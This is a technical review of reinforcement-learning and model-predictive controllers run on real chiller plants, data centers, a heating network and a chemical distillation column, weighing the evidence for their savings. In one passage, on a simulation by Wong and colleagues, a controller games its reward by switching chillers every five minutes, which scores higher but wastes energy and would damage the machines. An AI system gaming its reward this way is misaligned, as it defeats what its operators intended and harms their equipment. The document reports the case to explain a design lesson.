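Building managers can usually tell whether a situation is acceptable when they see it, but before the trials they had never needed to list every unacceptable situation in advance in a form that software could use. Some constraints were complicated. For example, the limit on one temperature depended on six other measurements and settings, some of which could change over time.

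The developers considered replacing strict limits with penalties, so that BCOOLER could accept a small violation if it saved enough energy. But this requires someone to specify how much energy saving would justify, say, ten minutes of water one degree too warm, and the developers found it very hard to get such figures from people.

The constraints could also conflict. For example, one rule might require two chillers whenever the load is above 500 tons, while another forbids restarting a chiller within two hours of stopping it. If the load rises above 500 tons an hour after the second chiller stops, no action satisfies both rules. Several times in the trials, conflicts left BCOOLER with no permitted actions. The developers traced the conflicts and worked with Trane to fix them.

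They found other overly strict constraints by looking for cases where the conventional controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. Relaxing a constraint is reasonable when the plant already operates outside it without trouble. Overly strict constraints show up as an empty list or a missed saving, but this method doesn't find missing constraints, which may go unnoticed until the controller does something harmful.

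Frequent starts and stops wear chillers out, so one constraint allowed them to switch on and off no more than once every two hours. Before stopping a chiller, the controller would have had to predict whether the others could handle the load for the next two hours, but its networks forecast only 15 minutes ahead. The developers therefore wrote rules by hand to decide how many chillers to run. They left the order in which the chillers start to the conventional system, because it changes only every few weeks. The networks made the remaining decisions, so BCOOLER's learned part controlled less than its list of 12 values suggests.

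A later simulation by several members of the team shows what can happen without such a rule. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded controllers for saving power, keeping the temperature in range and using two chillers equally. They wanted each chiller to run for a few hours at a time, but one controller switched chillers on and off every five minutes because this evened out their use right away and earned more reward. It scored higher than the controller that behaved as intended, although it used more energy and would have damaged real chillers.

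Wong and colleagues tried adding a penalty for frequent switching, but the controllers failed to learn anything useful. The team succeeded by splitting the job between two learned controllers, a slow one that switched chillers and a fast one that adjusted temperatures. In the live trials, hand-written rules had handled the chiller switching.

### Drifting sensors and dirty heat exchangers

The plants changed over months and years of operation. Mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchangers, so the chiller gradually needs more power for the same cooling. Cleaning the exchangers restores its efficiency at once. The slow decline and the sudden recovery are both distribution shifts, but they put different demands on a learned controller.

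Daily retraining can follow a slow decline. After a cleaning, however, almost all the training data still come from the dirty chiller. If the training set covers a month, the first full day after the cleaning would add only about 3% to it. The forecasts could be wrong for some time, and all ten networks would probably be wrong in the same direction.

Temperature sensors also drift out of calibration, and BCOOLER learned to compensate. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the water leaving the plant. With a setpoint of 45 °F, the chiller delivered water that the main sensor measured at 43 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F at the main sensor, the limit. The warmer water saved energy.

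That correction works only while the two sensors disagree by the same amount. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor overnight, a setpoint of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F, two degrees over the limit. The plant's monitoring should detect this, because the main sensor would show the violation. The more worrying possibility is that the main sensor was the faulty one, in which case the water was too warm from the start and the monitoring missed it. Luo and colleagues present the learned correction as an improvement and do not discuss this possibility.

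The developers also found more ordinary data problems, such as sensors stuck at one value, readings that jumped or were physically impossible, gaps in the records, and measurements in different units from their constraints. A mismatch of units can disable a check. Water at 45 °F is about 7 °C, so a Celsius reading would always be far below a maximum of 45 written in Fahrenheit.

The team corrected what faulty data it could, dropped the rest from the training data and made a checklist that sped up the work at the second site. During live operation, automatic checks caught many faults, and the software filled short gaps with recent readings. People found other faults only by watching BCOOLER closely or by noticing that the plant had gone back to conventional control.

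### Why no remedy has a separate result

Luo and colleagues list eight remedies, including the unit tests, the smaller set of measurements, the hand-written chiller rules and the data cleaning, but they cannot say how much any of them helped. To measure one, they would have needed to run BCOOLER with and without it on the same plant, for long enough to cover a range of weather and loads. At three months per comparison, testing all eight would have taken two years. In that time the equipment would have aged, the sensors would have drifted, and the engineers would probably have kept improving the software that passes BCOOLER's commands to the machines, as they did several times during the trials.

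A good simulator would make such comparisons practical. After the trials, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues built one and checked it against data from a large cooling system (*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Each five-minute step takes 20 to 40 seconds to simulate, according to Wong and colleagues, so three months of operation would take about 6 to 12 days. The results would still depend on whether the simulator included faults like those in the real plants, such as drifting sensors and fouled chillers.

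The savings of 9% and 13% therefore came from the whole project, including the months engineers spent correcting data, constraints and software. A site that copied only the algorithm would have little reason to expect the same result. Luo and colleagues do not report what the work cost. Khabbazi and colleagues found cost information in only 13 of the 104 papers they reviewed. One of these reported that model predictive control took 239 person-days of work in a single commercial building. On a small plant, that much labor could easily cost more than the electricity saved.

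Trane still runs chiller plants on programmed rules. Its sales brochure, *Chiller plant control* (2026), describes "AI Control" as an optional layer that adjusts the rules' setpoints and compensates for drift. The brochure gives no savings figure and does not mention the trials with Google. Refindustry's *Trane Technologies launches BrainBox AI Lab for sustainable HVAC and building operations* reports that Trane bought BrainBox AI, a developer of autonomous building controls, in January 2025. The lab formed after the purchase is working on model predictive control with a learned model of the building. Trane Technologies (2026) announced savings of up to 19% in early testing and said field trials would be next.

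## Controllers trained in simulators or on past records: data halls and a German heating network

BCOOLER had to run its plants for some time before its networks learned what each setting did, because the conventional controller's records contained too little variation. Engineers have tried to shorten or avoid that period by experimenting deliberately for a few hours, using simulators, and finding methods that learn more from old records. Controllers developed in each of these ways have now run real equipment. A German heating network is the only case here with published results from both a simulator and the real plant. Its learned controller beat the conventional rules in simulation but did worse than them in practice.

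### Three hours of random settings at Google

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on one of Google's server floors. Dozens of air handling units, each with a fan and a water valve, use chilled water to cool the hot air from the servers. They then blow the cooled air into the cold aisles, the corridors from which the servers draw air.

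Each unit had its own PID controllers, which kept its outgoing air a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. Since the units did not coordinate, some could sit nearly idle while others ran at full capacity, and a layer of supervisory software had to rebalance them. The learned controller took over this work and set every fan and valve itself, every 30 seconds. It was a model predictive controller with a simple linear model:

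x[t] = Σ A<sub>k</sub> x[t−k] + Σ B<sub>k</sub> u[t−k] + C d[t−1], with k from 1 to 5

Here x represents the temperatures and air pressures on the floor, u the fan speeds and valve openings, and d the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water, neither of which the controller can change. The team fitted A, B and C to data. B matters most for control because it contains the effect of each fan and valve.

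The team estimated these effects by varying the fan and valve settings at random for three hours. At each step, every setting changed by a random amount, up to a maximum, and stayed within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. For example, if a fan may run between 40% and 70% and change by up to 5 points per step, a fan at 68% can move to anywhere from 63% to 70%. The limits protected the servers and the machinery. Because the settings changed independently, the team could tell one fan's effect from another's.

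The team compared this model with two others. One was trained on a week of records from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data. The other was trained on three hours of data from a controller that always took the action that looked best at the time, without experimenting. Each model then controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. When temperatures and pressures were close to target, the average score for combined fan speed and water use, where lower is better, was 110 for the model trained on experimental data, 118 for the one trained on PID records and 140 for the third.

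The PID controllers had kept the difference between the air and water temperatures constant, so a model could fit the controllers' records by learning that difference and ignoring the valves. BCOOLER's early networks had the same fault.

A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), pointed out in the published reviews that the incoming water was at a different temperature in one of the three tests, and asked for a fairer comparison. Lazic and colleagues had sorted the results by water temperature and server load, and the model from the random experiment was cheapest in all four groups. That mostly answers the objection for the comparison with the costliest model. The advantage over the model from the week of records is less certain, since it was only 3% in the group with the warmest water and highest load,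 and each model was tested for about one day.

The learned controller cut the cost measure by 18% compared with the original PID controllers. The measure only approximates actual spending, which fell by 6%, or by about 9% when the controller regulated the cold aisles directly. The PID controllers were still cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. Lazic and colleagues write that a precise figure would need longer experiments. Their more useful result is that the model needed little data, since conventional methods take weeks to set up a new floor.

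### Meta's simulator and its single setpoint

Meta ruled out learning on the live system because a bad experiment could overheat the servers. Most of its data centers use outdoor air for cooling. Large fans push the air through filters and, when it is too hot or dry, through a chamber where water evaporates into it. Existing control loops handle the temperature and humidity. The learned controller chooses only the setpoint for the fans' airflow, in cubic feet per minute.

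According to an engineering post by Meta, the training software starts from a real past state of the data center, tries many airflow settings in a simulator and keeps the ones that earn the highest reward. It then trains the policy on these examples and repeats the process. The simulator calculates heat flows from the building's geometry, materials and equipment, so it can also simulate conditions that have never occurred at the site, or model a newly opened building that has no records.

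In an earlier post, Meta (2022) reported testing the simulator on a severe winter storm in Texas in February 2021, when the outdoor temperature fell to −2 °F. The team gave the simulator the building's initial state, then only the outdoor conditions, the server load and the setpoints for temperature and airflow. Over 15 days, the simulated supply-air temperature differed from the measured one by 0.5 °F on average. On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 1.3 °F.

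These results are good, but supply temperature is an easy test. A feedback loop held the real air near its setpoint, and the simulator included a copy of that loop, so both temperatures would stay close to the setpoint even if the simulated building gained or lost heat at somewhat the wrong rate. Such an error would show up more in the size of the loop's corrections. Meta reports that the simulator also reproduced the command to the dampers that mix hot and cold air, but gives no error figure. The airflow in the storm test also came from the site's records, so the test could not show the effect of supplying less air than the site had used, as a controller trained to save fan energy would try to do.

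The better evidence is the pilot, which began at one data-center region in 2021 and had run for a couple of years when Meta reported on it. On average, it used 20% less energy for the supply fans and 4% less water, and temperatures stayed within the permitted range. Since fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, about 7% less air would save 20% of the energy. Meta does not explain how it measured the saving. It plots the learned setpoint against the original control logic's setpoint and notes that airflow savings convert easily into energy, which suggests that the 20% may be partly calculated. Meta also leaves out the small fans inside the servers, which may have to work harder when the building supplies less air.

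Meta was extending the controller to its other existing data centers at the time. It has not published the saving that the simulator predicted, so it is unclear how closely the pilot's results matched the prediction.

### Why untried actions look better than they are

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on past records alone, without a simulator or any experiments. Its main weakness comes from the way many algorithms estimate action values. They repeatedly adjust the estimate for each recorded action toward a target:

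target = r + γ × (highest estimated value among all actions in the next state)

The highest estimate may be for an action that nobody ever took. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, explains that taking the maximum selects the estimate with the most optimistic error, and that this error then spreads to other estimates through the training targets.

Suppose the fans in a server hall have always run at medium or high speed, never at low speed. Each step carries a penalty of 1 at medium speed, 2 at high speed and 41 at low speed, which would overheat the servers. For simplicity, the hall returns to the same condition after every step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Running at medium speed forever has a value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − …, or −10. One step at high speed followed by medium speed forever has a value of −2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11, and one step at low speed followed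 by medium speed forever has a value of −41 − 9 = −50.

A network trained on the records might estimate the values for medium and high speed correctly. The records contain no data for low speed, so the network might extend the trend, in which each reduction in speed raises the value by 1 point. It would then estimate low speed at −9, the highest of the three, and the next round of training would use −9 in the targets for the other two. The target for medium speed would become −1 + 0.9 × (−9) = −9.1. As the estimates for medium and high speed rose, the trend would raise the estimate for low speed as well.

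| Round of training | High speed | Medium speed | Low speed (never tried) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −11 | −10 | −9 |
| 1 | −10.1 | −9.1 | −8.1 |
| 2 | −9.3 | −8.3 | −7.3 |
| 10 | −5.1 | −4.1 | −3.1 |
| After many rounds | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| True value | −11 | −10 | −50 |

Eventually, low speed appears to have no drawback, so the policy chooses it. An overly pessimistic first guess would have done little damage, because taking the maximum would have excluded it. A controller learning on the live plant would have tried low speed at some point, recorded the overheating and lowered its estimate, but offline training never collects that measurement.

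Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They tested its effect by training two copies of an algorithm on the same data from a simulated hopping robot. The copy that only learned from the results performed much worse in every trial than the copy that chose the robot's actions. Even with a million steps of data from an expert policy, the offline learner soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, and failed. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) reports that collecting more of the same data does not solve the problem.

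BCOOLER avoided this feedback because its developers fitted its forecasts to measurements taken over the next 15 minutes, not to other estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a different remedy, letting the policy choose only actions that resemble those in the records. This is safer, but it limits how far the policy can improve on the operators or controllers that produced the records. In a data center where the fans have hardly changed speed for a year, the limit could rule out most of the possible savings.

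### A physical rule in place of missing data

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce that limit by using a rule from physics. They worked in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China that host a video-sharing site. Each room had 10 or 11 cooling units, and every five minutes the policy set the fan speed and valve opening of each unit it controlled. The training data were 20 months of records from one room and 15 months from the other, all collected under conventional control.

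Before training the policy, the team trained a model of how heat moves through the room. The model links each sensor to its neighbors and to the nearest cooling units, so it does not have to learn from scarce data which machines affect which sensors. One half of the model predicts how the room will change over the next step, and the other half starts from the later state and predicts the change back to the earlier one. The team required the two predictions to cancel out because the basic laws of motion work equally well forward and backward in time.

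If the forward half predicts that an aisle at 24.0 °C will warm by 0.3 °C, then the backward half, starting from 24.3 °C with the same settings, should predict a change of −0.3 °C. If it predicts −0.1 °C, the mismatch is 0.2 °C. (The real model makes this comparison on an internal encoding of all the readings, not on single temperatures.) The rule requires only that the two halves describe the same step consistently, and does not require heat to flow from cold air to hot servers.

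Software can make this check for any action, including one that the records do not contain, because it needs no measured outcome. The policy is trained to maximize

λ × (estimated value) − (distance from the recorded action)² − (disagreement between the two halves)

where λ sets the weight of the first term. The second term keeps the policy near familiar actions. The third steers it away from actions for which the model contradicts itself, so the second need not be so strict. The check has an obvious limit, since both halves could agree on the same wrong prediction. It did help in practice. On a small test rig, the team trained the policy with and without the rule, and the version with it used less energy for cooling.

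The data center's operator let the policy control four units in a room, then six, then all of them. The experiments totaled more than 2,000 hours over 2024. The cold aisles stayed below their 25 °C limit throughout, and for each kilowatt-hour the servers consumed, the units used 14–21% less energy than under PID control.

The percentage saving covers only the cooling units inside the rooms, not the chillers and pumps elsewhere in the building. Under PID control, the units in the first room used about 4.3% as much electricity as the servers. In the best test they used 3.4%, so a 21% saving came to about 0.9% of the servers' consumption. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which could shift some of the cooling work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming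 water, but do not report the chillers' energy use.

The largest savings, 20% and 21%, come from autumn runs of about two days and one day, when the policy controlled every unit. The team compared them with periods of six or seven hours on two days in May. A pair of two-week runs in one room is more convincing. The policy controlled four units from June 17 to July 1, and the PID controllers ran the same four from July 2 to 16. The policy used less energy at every level of server load, though Zhan and colleagues give no overall percentage for this test. Four of the paper's authors work for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the research and supported the experiments.

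The team could not risk other learning methods in the data center, so it tried them on the test rig, which had 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter limit of 22 °C. Two of the methods saved energy but let the cold aisle get too warm. One of these was conservative Q-learning, a well-known offline method that lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions to counter overestimation.

### The Darmstadt heating network

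The clearest measurement of the gap between simulation and reality comes from a trial at a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where a learned controller ran a hot-water network. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the trial. Two gas engines produce heat and electricity, and a boiler produces only heat. A storage tank holds heat for later, so the engines can run when electricity prices make that worthwhile. The network should supply water at 70 °C during production and at 55 °C when it only heats the building.

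The controller was trained entirely in a simulator. Every three minutes it set each engine and the boiler to off or one of two setpoints, and set the tank to charge, discharge or stand idle. Local controls still moved the pumps and valves. If the temperature in a second, passive tank left a safe range, the old rules took over until the temperature returned to that range.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
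|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO<sub>2</sub> (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |
| Total reward (closer to zero is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In 90 simulated days, the learned controller cost 18% less than the rules, kept the water slightly closer to its target, and had a 27% smaller total penalty. In three days on the real network, it cost about 4% more than the rules, its temperature shortfall was more than three times as large, and its total penalty was about three times as large. It still ran stably, and its emissions were slightly lower.

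Three days is a short test, and the two real runs started with different amounts of heat in the tanks, which affects the total reward. The difference of 0.3 cents could easily be chance. The difference between shortfalls of 3.5 °C and 1.1 °C is less likely to be chance, partly because the team repeated the same factory operation and heat demand for both controllers.

Several of the problems Lademann and colleagues identify were already present in the simulator. The controller repeatedly charged and discharged the tank and never used the second engine. This kept the system stable but did not take advantage of changes in electricity prices, which was the tank's purpose. One reason was the controller's limited inputs. It received current prices but no forecasts, so it could not plan to save heat for an evening when prices would be high. Each tank also had only three temperature sensors. Hot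 water floats on cold water, so if the top sensor reads 70 °C and the middle one 45 °C, the boundary could be almost anywhere between them, and the amount of stored heat is uncertain.

The choice of actions had a similar effect. Three options for each of four machines give 81 combinations, few enough to learn quickly and operate reliably. But the team took the options from the existing rules, which left the controller less room to improve on those rules.

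The reward was a weighted sum of monetary costs and penalties for problems without a price, such as cool water and frequent starts. The team used the old rules as a reference for setting the weights, which is reasonable but still leaves room for judgment. Delayed rewards made the problem harder. At three minutes a step, a day is 480 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a saving one day ahead would count for only 0.8% of an immediate one (0.99<sup>480</sup> ≈ 0.008). With 0.999, it would count for 62%. The team searched for a suitable factor during training, but Lademann and colleagues still think the final one gave too little weight to future rewards.

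These choices help explain why the controller did not save more. But it had the same sensors, actions and reward in the simulator and still beat the rules there, so they cannot by themselves explain the gap between its simulated and real results. The main remaining suspected cause is inaccuracy in the simulator, although poor information about the tanks may have done more harm on the real network than in simulation. The team had calibrated the simulator on real data, and over a two-day check its totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Some of the calibrated values were also at the edge of their permitted range, which is often a sign that they are making up for something missing from the model.

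The simulator was less accurate for the learned controller than for the old rules, so its error of 5–6% matters more than it seems to beside a simulated saving of 18%. Under the old rules, the shortfall was 1.1 °C both in the simulator and in reality. Under the learned controller, it was 0.9 °C in the simulator but 3.5 °C in reality.

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) describes simulation optimization bias, a general reason to expect this pattern. Training searches for the policy with the best simulated result, and some policies do well because of the simulator's mistakes. Suppose two policies both cost 8 cents per kWh, and the simulator independently puts each at either 7 or 9 with equal probability. Its errors average zero, but at least one policy will appear to cost 7 cents three times out of four, so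 the apparent winner appears to cost 7.5 cents on average. With ten such policies, the winner almost always appears to cost 7. Engineers wrote the old rules without searching the simulator for the best score, so the rules gain little from its errors. Offline training has a similar bias, because taking the maximum favors overestimates.

Researchers often train a controller on many versions of the simulator, each with slightly different, randomly chosen physical properties, so that it cannot rely on one version's mistakes. Muratore and colleagues used this method to train controllers for two small balancing machines, and the controllers then worked on the real machines without further training. For a heating network, the versions would need to differ in properties such as heat losses and the delay before an engine delivers heat. The method does not help with an effect that all the versions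 leave out.

### What a saving in simulation is worth

Most published evidence on learned control of data centers comes from simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classifies 28 studies of control methods. Of these, 18 tested their method only in simulation, and 5 tested it on physical hardware or in a working facility. The counts are approximate because one person classified the studies from their abstracts.

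The Darmstadt result is a reason to treat the savings in those 18 studies as optimistic, but it isn't enough to estimate by how much. It covers one network for three days, and Meta's pilot shows that a controller trained in a simulator can also work well. The difference may lie partly in the task. Meta's controller chose one setpoint whose effects appear quickly, while Darmstadt's coordinated four machines and stored heat for hours, which gave small simulator errors more time to build up.

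Researchers can still make a simulated saving more believable by reporting the simulator's error next to it. They can check that error at settings like those the learned controller will choose, not only at those the old controller used. A few hours of limited random changes to the settings, as on Google's server floor, would supply suitable data. The saving is also more believable if it holds up in a second simulator not used in training.

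*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long test of a learned heating controller in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller was trained on past data, without a simulator. It saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.3%. Some of that saving may have come from making the house less comfortable, since the occupants complained of discomfort three times and the controller kept the house cooler than model predictive control did. The earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in homes that Mulayim and colleagues knew of totaled 43 days.

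Developers can move from a simulator to a live plant in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator based on the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, sets out a plan to test its controllers on a small physical rig, then in shadow mode, and then on a small, non-critical part of a facility. In shadow mode, a controller receives live data, and its decisions are logged but not carried out. This is safe and can expose faulty sensor data or strange decisions, but it cannot measure a saving, because the plant never responds to the decisions. A controller like Darmstadt's could look sensible in shadow mode for weeks, and its temperature shortfall would appear only once it ran real machines. Simulators are still a practical place to start training, as they were for a butadiene distillation column in Japan, provided that the evidence for the saving comes from the plant.

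## The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials in Japan

Since 2022, a learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation column at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators had previously set these valves by hand. The controller sets them directly, with no PID loop to correct its outputs, whereas most of the controllers in the cooling and heating cases chose setpoints for simpler loops. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, built the controller using an algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

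### Two valves and three aims

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by distillation, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Heat at the bottom boils the mixture, vapor rises while liquid runs down, and the substance with the lower boiling point becomes concentrated toward the top. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so a small disturbance can spoil the separation.

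The operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level, because swings could make the butadiene less pure. They also wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat from other processes, and as little boiler steam, as possible. These aims can conflict because the supply of waste heat varies. If rain cools the tower and the liquid starts to rise, for example, operators can correct the level with more steam, which costs money, or with more waste heat, which is cheaper but might run short a few minutes later. In a 2026 talk at a Yokogawa conference, Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said that operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes to balance these aims (Control Global, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*).

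Production staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said they had tried to automate the valves with the plant's distributed control system and with advanced process control, a term that includes model predictive control, but neither attempt worked. The general reasons Yokogawa (2022) gives are that PID control copes poorly with several disturbances at once, and that advanced process control copes poorly with rapid vaporization, large changes in the raw material and changes in the machinery.

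These reasons are plausible, but they come from the company that sells the alternative. Model predictive control seems well suited to a problem with two interacting valves and a cost to minimize. The companies do not describe the model used in the earlier attempt, how long engineers worked on it or how it failed, so an outsider cannot tell whether the method or that installation was at fault.

### How the algorithm learns

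The algorithm is factorial kernel dynamic policy programming, or FKDPP. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute introduced it in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018). It grew out of robotics, where every trial on a real machine takes time and causes wear. Cui developed its direct forerunner at the institute in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States* (2017). That earlier algorithm had the kernel and the limit on policy change but not the factorial part.

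The limit comes from an older method, which *Dynamic Policy Programming with Function Approximation* introduced. Dynamic policy programming subtracts from the usual total reward a penalty for departing from the previous policy:

maximize E[ Σ γ<sup>t</sup> ( r<sub>t</sub> − D<sub>t</sub> / η ) ]

Here D measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and a smaller η makes the penalty heavier. The best new policy then follows a simple rule:

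new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated value)

Suppose the old policy is equally likely to open a valve slightly or leave it alone, the estimated reward is 5 points higher for opening it, and η is 0.1. The probability of opening the valve rises from 50% to 62%. After the next round of training, it rises to 73% if the estimate is the same, or falls back to 50% if the estimate is the opposite. A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate would switch completely from one action to the other when the estimate reversed. With little data, early estimates are often wrong, and gradual updates let some of the errors cancel out.

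The penalty also keeps each round's experience close to the last round's, so a small number of samples can cover the relevant situations fairly well. Cui tested the method on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. With 2 joints, it succeeded in 93% of attempts, while two similar kernel methods without the penalty succeeded in 84% and 86%. With 40 joints, it succeeded in 77%, compared with 22% and 2% for the other two.

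This limit applies to changes in the policy between rounds of training. It does not restrict how far or how fast the finished controller may move a valve, so it is not a safety limit.

The kernel reduces the work of estimating values when there are many sensors. A simple method lays a grid over all possible readings. With 10 sensors and 9 grid points for each, the grid has about 3.5 billion points. A kernel method instead stores examples from experience and compares each new situation x with them:

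estimated value = α<sub>1</sub> k(x, x<sub>1</sub>) + α<sub>2</sub> k(x, x<sub>2</sub>) + …

The function k measures the similarity between two situations, and training fits the weights α. A common choice for k is exp(−distance²/width²). If the width is 5 percentage points of liquid level, a level of 52% has a similarity of 0.85 to a stored example at 50% and 0.08 to one at 60%, so the example at 50% counts for much more. With this k, a situation unlike every stored example has similarities close to zero, and the estimate contains almost no information. Cui's algorithm stored a new example only if it differed enough from the existing ones. It needed fewer than 200 examples for a five-joint arm, compared with 1.2 million points for the full grid.

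The factorial part reduces the number of options the controller must evaluate. Twenty valves with five options each have about 95 trillion combinations. Treating each valve as a separate factor leaves only 100 options to evaluate, but it can miss effects that depend on a particular combination. For two valves, the reduction is only from 25 to 10, so this part probably mattered less on the butadiene column than it would across a whole plant.

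The developers designed the algorithm for whole plants. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested a version with a faster approximation of the kernel in a commercial simulator of a chemical plant. It learned a stable policy without a model of the process and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller. This was a more demanding comparison than the one at Yokkaichi.

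### What "30 trials" leaves out

Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's developers at Yokogawa, told Indian Chemical News in *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious* that FKDPP needed 30 learning trials on a plant simulator. Small policy changes, stored examples and a shorter list of actions help keep that number low. A trial is presumably a whole simulated run with many decisions. If each run had 100 steps, as Cui's robot-arm runs did, and the controller made one decision every 15 minutes, 30 runs would cover about a month of simulated operation.

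The count may also leave out runs engineers make to find good training settings, such as η. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a study on the same kind of simulated plant, reports that this trial and error takes up much of the time needed to get reinforcement learning working. Learning from few trials is most valuable on real equipment. In a simulator, extra trials mainly take computing time, and the rest of the work takes far longer. The Yokkaichi project lasted 18 months. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan said a typical deployment takes one to two years.

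### From simulator to closed loop

The project began in August 2020, with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry for industrial safety technology. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column from the plant's design information, and Sakura said the team also used plant data. FKDPP learned its policy entirely in the simulator.

Engineers then checked the policy against past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They repeated the check with live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If an action was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team retrained the policy.

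Like shadow mode, this review could not show how the column would respond, so the controller ran in advisory mode for the next six months. Operators read its recommended valve positions and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. If the simulator had been inaccurate, as was suspected at Darmstadt, the errors could have shown up during this period, while a person still approved every move.

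If operators reject the advice that surprises them, however, advisory mode never tests the controller's most unusual actions on the column. Something like this may have happened at Yokkaichi. When the controller began moving the valves itself, it still did things the operators had not thought of, and operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop it.

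### The 35-day run

The controller ran the column in closed loop for 840 hours, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Sakura said there was no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Yokogawa made the slightly weaker claim that "basically, no human intervention was required." At their previous rate, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in that period.

The companies had set the test's length in advance. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that success required at least 30 days entirely under the learned controller, before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. The companies are therefore unlikely to have picked a good month afterwards. But the target also gave the team a reason to leave the controller running when operators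 called. The calls suggest that operators did not feel free to switch it off on their own judgment, at least at first.

The run is good evidence that the controller could operate the column, but weaker evidence that it did so better than people, because the column had already produced on-specification butadiene most of the time, with occasional brief upsets. If those upsets came at random about once every two months, about 56% of 35-day periods under manual control would also have none. Hasegawa writes that the quality during the run equaled that of average periods of normal operation.

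### A year of weather and a 40% steam saving

The run covered only winter conditions. After the shutdown, the controller went back into service in April 2022 and ran for most of a year, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C and the raw material changed daily. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller kept the level stable and the product within specification throughout, and that ENEOS Materials formally adopted it.

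Yokogawa also reports that the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. But in a later account of the project, the company describes a new, more stable version of the model that started in April 2022, so the restart is not a clean test of how an unchanged model handles the distribution shift caused by modified equipment. Sakura's report that the controller had kept working through later regular shutdowns is more relevant, though Sakura does not say what changed on the column or in the software.

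Staff said that the controller held the level within 5% of its target, and that they wanted to bring this down to about 2%.

According to Yokogawa, the controller cut steam use and the related CO<sub>2</sub> emissions by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote defines the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", which may be only part of the column's steam. If a column used 10 tons an hour, 4 of them to hold the level, a 40% cut in those 4 tons would save 1.6 tons, or 16% of the total. Yokogawa does not give the tonnage, the dates of the baseline period or any correction for weather, production and the supply of waste heat.

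Those factors alone are unlikely to explain a saving this large, and it makes sense that the controller would save steam. A person who can adjust the valves only every 15 minutes has good reason to keep extra steam flowing as a margin. A controller that continually coordinates both valves can work with a smaller margin and use waste heat when it is available. Staff also said that a person cannot operate two valves at the same time.

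But conventional software could also remove some of that margin. Nobody has published what a well-built model predictive controller would save on this column. The project also produced a dynamic simulator of the column, which the earlier attempts may have lacked. A fair comparison would give both methods that simulator and a similar amount of engineering time. The two controllers could then alternate in running the column, as BCOOLER and Trane's rules did on the chiller plants.

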